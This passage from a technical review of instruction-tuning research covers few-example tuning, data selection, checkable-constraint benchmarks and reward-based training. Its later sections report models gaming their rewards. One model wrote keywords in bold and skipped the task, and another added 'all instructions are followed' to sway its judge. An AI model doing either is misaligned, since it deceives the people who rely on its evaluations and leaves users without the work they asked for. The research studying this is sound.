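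Gudibande and colleagues concluded more broadly that developers should work on better base models instead of imitation. *How Far Can Camels Go?* agrees that open models were still well behind ChatGPT, but argues that distillation can bring large improvements if the data cover a wide range of skills. In its tests, training on ShareGPT conversations alone raised LLaMA's scores by 7 points on exam questions, 12.5 in mathematics and 5.5 in programming. Gudibande and colleagues had found no improvement on exam questions or programming with partly the same data. The exam results may differ because their prompts included five worked examples, which gave the untuned LLaMA more help with the form of the answer, while the other study's prompts had none. This can't explain the difference in programming, where neither study gave examples.

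Evol-Instruct is better evidence for the reply. The model trained on it scored over four times as high in mathematics as the one trained on Alpaca-style data, and more than twice as high in programming, although ChatGPT wrote the responses for both. Format alone is unlikely to explain gains that large, since a model has to work out the right number or write a program that runs. The skills a model can learn from ChatGPT's responses seem to depend on the instructions ChatGPT was given. Most people on ShareGPT were not asking for mathematics, and everyday conversations contain little reasoning to learn from.

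### The older collections in mixed data

The paper that made the side-by-side comparison used its results to choose the training data for its own models, called Tülu. This data combined seven datasets: Flan 2022, the step-by-step answers, Dolly, OpenAssistant, GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. It included Super-NaturalInstructions and P3 only through Flan 2022.

The full mixture of research datasets and chatbot conversations had the best average at 13 billion parameters, although it was best on only two of the six tests. Compared with ShareGPT alone, it raised the mathematics score from 27.0 to 40.5 and the score on questions in other languages from 30.5 to 45.6. At 65 billion parameters, both models scored 59.0 in mathematics. The mixture's main remaining advantage was a 25-point lead on questions in other languages, a test that rewards short, exact answers, and it was behind on exam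 questions, programming and AlpacaEval.

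## 2023 to 2026: How little data is enough, and what that says about its role

Self-Instruct's results had nearly levelled off after about 16,000 generated instructions. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a strong base model into a good chatbot with only 1,000 examples. They explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Other researchers then got usable chatbots with even less tuning or none. These results support the hypothesis fairly well for ordinary helpful answers, but they are much weaker evidence about following exact requirements, such as a word limit, because the tests mostly had a judge assess a response's overall quality.

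### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and added 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. To keep that style, the team excluded Stack Exchange answers that were short, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.

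The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples to make LIMA, and had crowdworkers compare its responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The workers rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA tuned on all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves. A separate group of them wrote training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

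The team then read 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses. More varied examples did improve the ratings, and filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

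LIMA was weak at longer conversations. None of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. When the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as more evidence that the model already had the ability. The result also means that 1,000 excellent examples may not bring out an ability that none of them requires. The team similarly found that as few as six relevant examples could determine whether the model produced complex text structures at all.

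### Three examples in the prompt

If tuning only teaches style, a base model might pick up the style from its prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports two tests of this idea. In one, a tuned model responded to 1,000 queries, and the researchers checked how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" or "However" at the start of a sentence.

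This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because at each position the base model gets everything the tuned model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the base model only has to continue an answer that has already begun. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, also point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet it could be very hard to work out which of its other moves to change, and how. Similarly, a single forbidden word breaks a constraint even if the two models agree on every other token.

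In the other test, the researchers used a method they called URIAL, which put general guidelines and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, before each request. The example answers restated the question, listed several points and ended with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher than its tuned version, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, compared with 4.47 for its tuned version. The researchers still expected tuning to be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents that carry out actions.

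*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
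| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting came much closer to tuning on first answers than on follow-ups, which is unsurprising because the examples contained no follow-ups. Adding a second exchange to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. The companies' tuned models had far more training than LIMA, often including reinforcement learning, so the gaps in the table don't measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning. With good examples, the two methods were almost equal on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

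Some of URIAL's success also came from how the program chose tokens. When the program always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, the base model of a later Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared to 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version scored about the same under every setting tested.

### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on LIMA's responses alone, without the instructions. They also trained models on instruction-response pairs from a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model to the same base model tuned on LIMA's complete examples, adjusted for length. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

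| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone worked because the base models already associated responses with the instructions they answered. Llama-2-7B gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time before tuning, and 77.4% afterwards. But before tuning, both responses were much less likely than other continuations, such as another question. Training raised the probability of responses in general, and the model could then generate a suitable one.

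Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in prompts. With three examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 on first answers when the examples included both questions and answers, and 6.83 when they included only answers. Mismatched pairs did much more harm. With six examples, moving each answer to the next question cut the score from 7.81 to 2.13. A model seems able to do without instructions in its examples, but its responses can get much worse when the examples pair instructions with the wrong answers.

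The narrow tasks are an even harder test of the hypothesis, because a poem is the wrong style for most requests. Yet a model tuned on poems wrote normal prose when asked how US states got their names. The model tuned on mathematics did too, although it often added the marker that came before final numbers in its training data. Only the chess model stuck to its training task, answering almost everything with a chess game.

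Hewitt and colleagues then replaced training with three handwritten rules. One made the end of the response more likely as it got longer, another discouraged repeated words, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. Each rule gives a token *w* a score after the text so far, *x*. If the scores add up to *r*(*w*, *x*), the new probability is

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, e^{r(v,x)}}$$

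Suppose the base model has just finished an answer and gives the end marker a probability of 0.02. If the marker's score has risen to 4 and all other scores are 0, its weight becomes 0.02 × e⁴, or about 1.09, compared with 0.98 for everything else combined. The marker's new probability is about 0.53, so the model will probably stop instead of inventing another question. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with all three rules and 10.4% without the rule about ending.

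Hidden instruction data is unlikely to explain all this, since OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any in pretraining. But the opponent set a low standard. It was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples, and most of the alternatives still lost to it at least three quarters of the time. A judge can also prefer responses with wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on LIMA's examples with one tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's responses more often, even though that model got many test problems wrong.

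### What fine-tuning adds and damages

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that SFT on open datasets added no useful knowledge and often made models less accurate. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller added set. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, and its responses did not improve when the data grew from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000. But GPT-4 rated models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and helpful than models fully tuned on 326,000.

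Many of the invented facts seemed to come from the tuning data. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned model borrowed phrases from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another model answered a question about what causes the northern lights by listing places to see them, because the training data included a question about where to see them. Human experts linked 87% of a sample of false or unhelpful phrases from full tuning to particular training examples, compared with 13.9% for LoRA.

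This suggests that the examples caused the errors, but doesn't prove it. Common phrases will turn up somewhere in a large dataset anyway, and Ghosh and colleagues did not retrain the models without the suspect examples. They also used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, for both methods. Zhou and colleagues started with a rate one-fifth as high, and Hewitt and colleagues chose that same lower rate for Llama-2-7B after trying several, so full fine-tuning might have done less damage with smaller steps.

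Their advice about style is easier to accept. LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and a model trained on them has to write at length even when it knows little about the subject. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the responses and trained a model on the shorter versions. That model's answers had less depth but were more factual and helpful.

SFT can improve skills, contrary to the broader claim that it does not. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reported that training on step-by-step answers nearly tripled LLaMA's mathematics score. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for a specific field may add skills, but in their test on medical requests, a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 general examples did better than one fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

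*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined what SFT changes inside a model by comparing base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measured how similar the two versions were at each of the layers that process text in turn, with 1 meaning the same structure. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. That fits the idea that SFT mostly changes how a model expresses what it knows. Replacing a fifth of the layers in the 13-billion-parameter base model with tuned ones also changed its accuracy on exam questions by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, depending on which fifth was replaced. This is no sign of serious knowledge loss, although a multiple-choice exam would not detect facts that a model invents in a long answer.

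Mathematics was different. When the researchers trained OLMo 2 7B on mathematics with LoRA, the model solved 28% of test problems if they tuned every layer and 37.5% if they tuned only one group of middle layers. Tuning only the final layers did worse than tuning every layer, at least in the 1-billion-parameter model. So getting better at mathematics seems to require more than learning a new way to write answers.

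Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argues that overall similarity can hide important changes. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations, the lists of numbers that the layers produce, before and after. Their similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many narrower features. After training on natural language inference, the similarity of these features in a late layer was only 0.557, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. The autoencoder was trained on the model before this fine-tuning, so part of the drop may only mean that it fits the new activations less well. The model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how tuning changes a base model, but it does show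 that a small overall change can involve more than style.

### Keeping only the best examples

If a few good examples are enough, they could be selected from existing large datasets. The 2023 method AlpaGasus uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 1 to 5 and keeps the roughly 9,000 that score at least 4.5. The model tuned on this smaller set followed instructions better than one tuned on all of Alpaca. Ghosh and colleagues also found an improvement over the full data, but LoRA on its own did better still.

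*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), from the team that had tested URIAL on MT-Bench, tried a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B tuned on these examples to the same model tuned on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons, preferred the LIMA version in 28.3%, and judged the rest ties. People preferred it to a model tuned on all of Alpaca 71% of the time, even though the researchers had told them to ignore length. AlpaGasus would have discarded most of the 1,000 examples, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored them only 3.5.

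Zhao and colleagues argue that long responses contain more for a model to learn from and are harder to memorise. Output length alone can't explain the win over LIMA, because the two models wrote responses of similar length. But selecting training examples by length ignores what the user asked for. It would discard a correct one-word answer to a request for one word, and models need such examples to learn when to be brief.

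### Why exact constraints need more

The habits that make a chatbot helpful, such as answering the question, giving some detail and then stopping, suit almost any request, so a model can learn them from a small sample. Constraints, however, vary between requests. One user wants exactly three bullet points and another wants no commas, and the usual long, tidy answer may violate both. Training on a few polished answers could therefore make a model more helpful in general without teaching it to follow such constraints.

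Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, provide some of the best evidence for this difference. They selected 10% of two datasets by testing how much each example helped a model with related requests. Their starting point is a measure of difficulty for a response *y* to an instruction *x*:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL stands for perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. If a response has a perplexity of 10 on its own and 6 after its instruction, the difficulty is 0.6. If putting a candidate example before the instruction lowers the second perplexity to 5, the difficulty falls to 0.5, and the candidate's gain is 0.1. Han and Huang averaged these gains over five related but varied instructions, gave more weight to the less similar ones, and skipped candidates that closely resembled examples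 they had already chosen.

They compared the resulting models with models trained on the full datasets, WizardLM's evolved instructions and Alpaca-GPT4 (Alpaca with responses by GPT-4). The "lead" column gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge preferred the 10% model, minus the percentage on which it preferred the full-data model. The last column gives the range of scores on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints, for Han and Huang's subset and four others chosen by earlier methods.

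| Base model and dataset | Lead of the 10% model | Exam questions (MMLU), full data | MMLU, 10% | IFEval, full data | IFEval, five 10% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 21.5 | 61.81 | 63.45 | 48.83 | 34.11 to 42.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 16.9 | 61.32 | 64.90 | about 53 | 49.05 to 52.11 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 26.1 | 51.40 | 54.73 | 41.74 | 32.77 to 38.35 |
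| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 30.8 | 51.15 | 56.31 | 50.92 | 47.75 to 48.48 |

Models trained on the smaller sets did better on exam questions and in the judge's ratings, but all of them did worse on IFEval than the model trained on the full data. The selection methods differ widely, so a flaw in one of them can't explain the pattern. Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on having enough data than on its quality.

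The table also suggests that the kind of instruction matters more than the number of examples. With either base model, all five subsets of WizardLM beat the whole of Alpaca-GPT4 on IFEval, though each subset had at most 7,000 examples. WizardLM makes some instructions harder by adding constraints, so its subsets probably contained many more requests of the kind that IFEval tests. Alpaca-GPT4's simpler instructions may include so few constraints that discarding 90% of the data leaves hardly any, which would also explain why selection lowered scores more with Alpaca-GPT4 than with WizardLM.

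Han and Huang did not count the constraints in each subset, and their IFEval comparison does not include a random 10% subset, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from having less data and how much from selection methods that favour other qualities. A direct test would keep the number of examples fixed, vary how many contain constraints, and check that each response meets them.

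## 2023 to 2026: Constraints a program can check, and training by reward

A short program can check whether a response stays under 100 words or avoids commas. Researchers first used such programs to test models, and later to train them by rewarding responses that passed. This training raised scores well above those reached with supervised fine-tuning, but some of the resulting models met every constraint and neglected the task.

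### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Models trained on Han and Huang's selected data did worse on this test than models trained on the full datasets. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, such as a word limit, a forbidden word, a required language, all capital letters or no commas. The researchers made each prompt by adding one to three random constraints to a simple request. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, removed those, and used the model to reword the remaining prompts. Then they checked and edited each prompt by hand.

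One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to give the name, location and year as numbered items in "less than 487 words". The checking program counts the words in the response and accepts it if there are fewer than 487. The paper's sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and it passes. "I don't know" would pass too, because the program checks neither the facts nor the numbered items. IFEval therefore measures whether a model obeys constraints, and gives almost no information about whether it does the task.

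A program can also reject a response that follows the instruction. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore has a strict score, for the response as written, and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries the response without its bold or italic markers, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes, and accepts it if any of the eight versions passes. Dropping the first line removes openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also bring an overlong response under its word limit.

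Researchers can count either the constraints a model meets or the prompts for which it meets every constraint. Under the strict rule, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 55.8% and 43.1%, respectively. Most later papers report the share of prompts fully satisfied.

### Instruction data written for the test

IFEval's list of constraints is public, so developers can write training data to match it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this for a family of open models. They wrote 33 example instructions covering IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. GPT-4o then wrote new instructions, each based on one example and, for variety, a short description of an imaginary person, such as a machine learning researcher. It also wrote the responses, producing 29,980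 pairs. The method was much like Self-Instruct's but aimed at a single skill.

These pairs made up only about 3% of the SFT data, but they appear to have had a large effect. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval after SFT, and 53.6 when the team left out all the data based on imaginary people. This data also included some mathematics and programming examples, but leaving out all the mathematics data lowered the score by only 2 points, so losing the constraint data probably caused most of the drop.

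The team then did preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For one set of pairs, they had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt and used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response. For another set, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, and the highest-rated became the preferred response.

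In one trial, the team ran checking programs on more than 66,000 of these responses that the judge preferred, and only about 26,000 met their constraints. But adding just those 26,000 improved the IFEval score by only 1 point, and the team used unchecked responses in the final mixture.

### IFBench

The Tülu 3 team kept IFEval's prompts out of the training data but still trained the model on IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. A group that included several of the same researchers later built IFBench to test how well models handle other kinds. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes its 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. The group collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote the rest. Most of the prompts combine a constraint with an unreleased request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with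 ChatGPT, and people checked that the two were compatible.

Some of the constraints are ordinary, such as a range for the number of words. Others are closer to puzzles, such as writing two statements for every question or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on these constraints, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval.

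The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at successive points in its training. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| SFT and preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
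| The same, then Tülu 3's own reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| SFT and preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the last IFBench score, but its results tables give 44.6. The 45.9 belongs to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

After SFT, the model scored 52 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, in which models learn IFEval's constraints instead of a general skill. The gap alone can't prove this, because the researchers deliberately made IFBench hard. Writing in alphabetical order would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model that had trained on neither.

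Two training experiments in the IFBench paper are better evidence that some of what a model learns is specific to the constraints it is trained on, down to the numbers in them. In the first, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and on similarly shifted ranges for other constraints, then tested on ranges it hadn't seen, such as 1 to 20 sentences. It did worse than a model trained on the tested ranges. In the second, adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training data raised the IFEval score but had much less effect on the IFBench score.

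### Training by reward

The last two rows of the table involve reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that pass a check. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name and used the method for mathematics and for IFEval's constraints. A response earned 10 points if it passed and none if it failed, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Their RLVR stage raised the IFEval score by only 1.3 points.

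Pyatkin and colleagues got much larger gains with a recipe designed for constraints:

1. Take a request from Tülu 3's SFT data.
2. Append up to six constraints, leaving out contradictory combinations. These come from IFEval's 25 kinds and from 29 new ones written for training.
3. Have the model write 16 responses.
4. Run a checking program for each constraint and add up the rewards.
5. Make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable.

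The fifth step uses the GRPO algorithm, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of its group. The SFT dataset supplies only the requests, so nobody has to write a response that meets all six constraints.

For a response to a prompt with *n* constraints, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the result of the check for constraint *i*, and the multiplier *m*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ can make some constraints count more than others. Suppose a prompt asks why leaves change colour, in at most 60 words, without commas, and with the word "sunlight" exactly twice. Let each check give 1 or 0 and set every multiplier and weight to 1. With four responses instead of 16, the rewards might be:

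| Response | At most 60 words | No commas | "Sunlight" twice | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | –1 |

Training makes A more probable and D less probable, while B and C have little effect. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from this prompt. The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation of leaf colour is correct.

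Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. A training run took about a day on eight GPUs.

The rise from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench overstates how well the model generalized, because the training constraints are not as separate from the test as Pyatkin and colleagues suggest. One of the 29 training constraints requires a given keyword to appear at a specified position in a specified sentence, and IFBench includes the same constraint in almost identical words. Several others closely resemble test constraints. For example, one requires a palindrome, and the test version requires ten. Still, scores rose from 35.2 to 64.3 on format constraints and from 7.0 to 48.1 on word-choice constraints, and a few near-duplicates are unlikely to explain gains that large.

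The method also works on base models. After RLVR on constraints, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The IFBench score was about 10 points higher than that of the model that began with SFT and preference tuning. The base models also learned to reason before answering, which may be why they did better. But Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on school mathematics. It had learned to satisfy constraints but lacked the general usefulness that ordinary instruction data normally provides.

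### The same checks used for preference tuning

Programs that check constraints can also sort responses into pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues compared this with training by reward on the same prompts, which had up to five constraints each. For DPO, they collected responses from five other models and made 31,751 pairs, each with a response that met every constraint and one that did not.

| Method and starting point | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict |
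|---|---|---|
| DPO, after SFT | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| GRPO, after SFT | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO, after SFT and preference tuning | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| GRPO, after SFT and preference tuning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a lead of 1.3 points is about four prompts and could easily be luck. In this comparison, then, GRPO had a clear advantage on familiar constraints but hardly any on new ones. Both GRPO models also scored far below the final model's 44.6, so other details of the training or scoring must matter a good deal.

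The DPO data had few fully correct responses to prompts with many constraints. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their responses, and they tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and only 2% for prompts with five. Neither DPO nor SFT can learn from a prompt that none of the models answered correctly, but GRPO can still learn from a response that meets three of five constraints when the others meet two.

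### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

RLVR on constraints lowered Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the model's responses to constrained prompts as if the constraint weren't there, and responses from before this training got higher ratings than those from after it. Some loss is unavoidable in that test, since a summary written in alphabetical order will rarely be good. But AlpacaEval tests general requests, so the model also got worse at tasks without such constraints.

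One example from the paper is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response had to use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, run to at least 972 words, and highlight at least six sections. A model trained too heavily on constraints repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did no mathematics. A program that only counts words and highlights would accept this response.

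Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent such responses by adding a reward model, as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. If *V* is the reward for constraints and *S* the reward model's score, the new reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the example about leaves, a string of keywords that met all three constraints would now earn 2.5, and a good explanation that met two would earn 3. The model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, so it lost very little there. It scored 86.1 on IFEval but only 30 on IFBench, where its gain was less than a quarter of the earlier one. It is hard to tell how much the new reward reduced that gain, because this run also used half as many responses per prompt.

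Lambert and colleagues had advised against adding a reward model's scores to RLVR, after finding that the scores made results noisier. But their experiment used mathematics problems, where a correct final answer means the model has done the task. When the checks cover only constraints, a response can pass them all without attempting the task, so a second signal is more useful.

### Checking what a program can't

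Many constraints, such as a request for a friendly tone, can't be checked by a simple program. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else. The reward was the average of the two scores.

The training prompts were built from responses in older instruction datasets, including Alpaca-GPT4, Evol-Instruct and OpenAssistant. A language model wrote constraints that each response already met, so at least one response is known to satisfy every constraint in a prompt. The 22,000 resulting prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge to check them.

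This training raised the strict IFEval score of the SFT version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5. The ablations below changed only how the researchers checked responses during training. CFBench tests a wider range of constraints.

| Checking method | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Program and reasoning model | 84.5 | 72 |
| Reasoning model for every constraint | 81.7 | 70 |
| Reasoning model, ignoring constraints a program could check | 76.2 | 73 |
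| Program, ignoring constraints that need a judge | 74.7 | 59 |
| Program and Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason first | 76.9 | 71 |

The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did almost as well alone as with the programs, but replacing it with a larger model that doesn't reason first lowered the IFEval score by nearly 8 points. The judge's reliability seems to matter more than its size. The disadvantage is that waiting for QwQ-32B's verdicts took about 80% of the training time.

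The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and Peng and colleagues conclude that their method leaves general abilities intact. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they started from a model without preference tuning, whose score was too low to fall much. Its final score was about the same as that of Pyatkin and colleagues' model after its decline. With a different starting model, the score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. A fair test would apply both methods to the same preference-tuned model.

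### Rubrics

Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for each request. Experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), Meta's test of 1,645 requests and conversations. Under one rubric, a response about hikes in the Ozarks must recommend five to eight hikes, order them from shortest to longest, and give each time in hours and minutes. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion, and a response counts as correct only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9.

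Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one model to write them and another to apply them. Training raised the second model's agreement with human experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as o3-mini's. Reinforcement learning with these two models raised Llama 4 Maverick's AdvancedIF average from 51.4 to 58.1 but barely changed its IFEval score, which was already 89.9.

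In early runs, the model learned to influence the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and similar clutter and one against incomplete responses. This worked in their experiments, but they had to notice the behavior before they could write a rule against it.

He et al. gave a reward only when a response met every criterion. This produced an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit, as in the formula with multipliers and weights. The stricter reward probably had an advantage because it matches the way they scored the test. They also report 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8. If 52.8 is correct, the mixture did worse than partial credit alone, so a stricter reward may not always be better.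 Partial credit could still be necessary for a weak model or a very hard prompt, because the strict reward is zero for every response when none meets all the criteria.

### Whether SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is too simple, although the results above seem to fit it. The slogan comes from a 2025 study of synthetic tasks by Chu and colleagues.

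Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B scored lower on IFEval than it had before training. After eight passes it scored 68.9, up from 64.2 before training, although it had trained only on mathematics. Short training runs can therefore make SFT look worse at generalizing than it is.

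The outcome also depended on the data and the model. A dataset with poorer solutions lowered Qwen3-14B's score to 52.8, and InternLM2.5-20B scored lower after training than before, even with the good data. Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 71.7, when the researchers removed the long reasoning and kept only the final solutions. This suggests it improved on IFEval mainly by learning to give a clear answer and stop, as GPT-3 had with Self-Instruct data, and less by learning to reason about constraints.

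The other half of the slogan needs qualifying too. Reinforcement learning on constraints transferred poorly to unfamiliar number ranges. When Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of constraint out of training, the IFEval score hardly changed if the category was letter case or format, but fell noticeably if it was length or keywords. Peng and colleagues found that the SFT version of Tülu 3 scored over 20 points higher on IFEval with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. The model could already write many of the correct responses, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from making those responses more likely, not from teaching a new skill.

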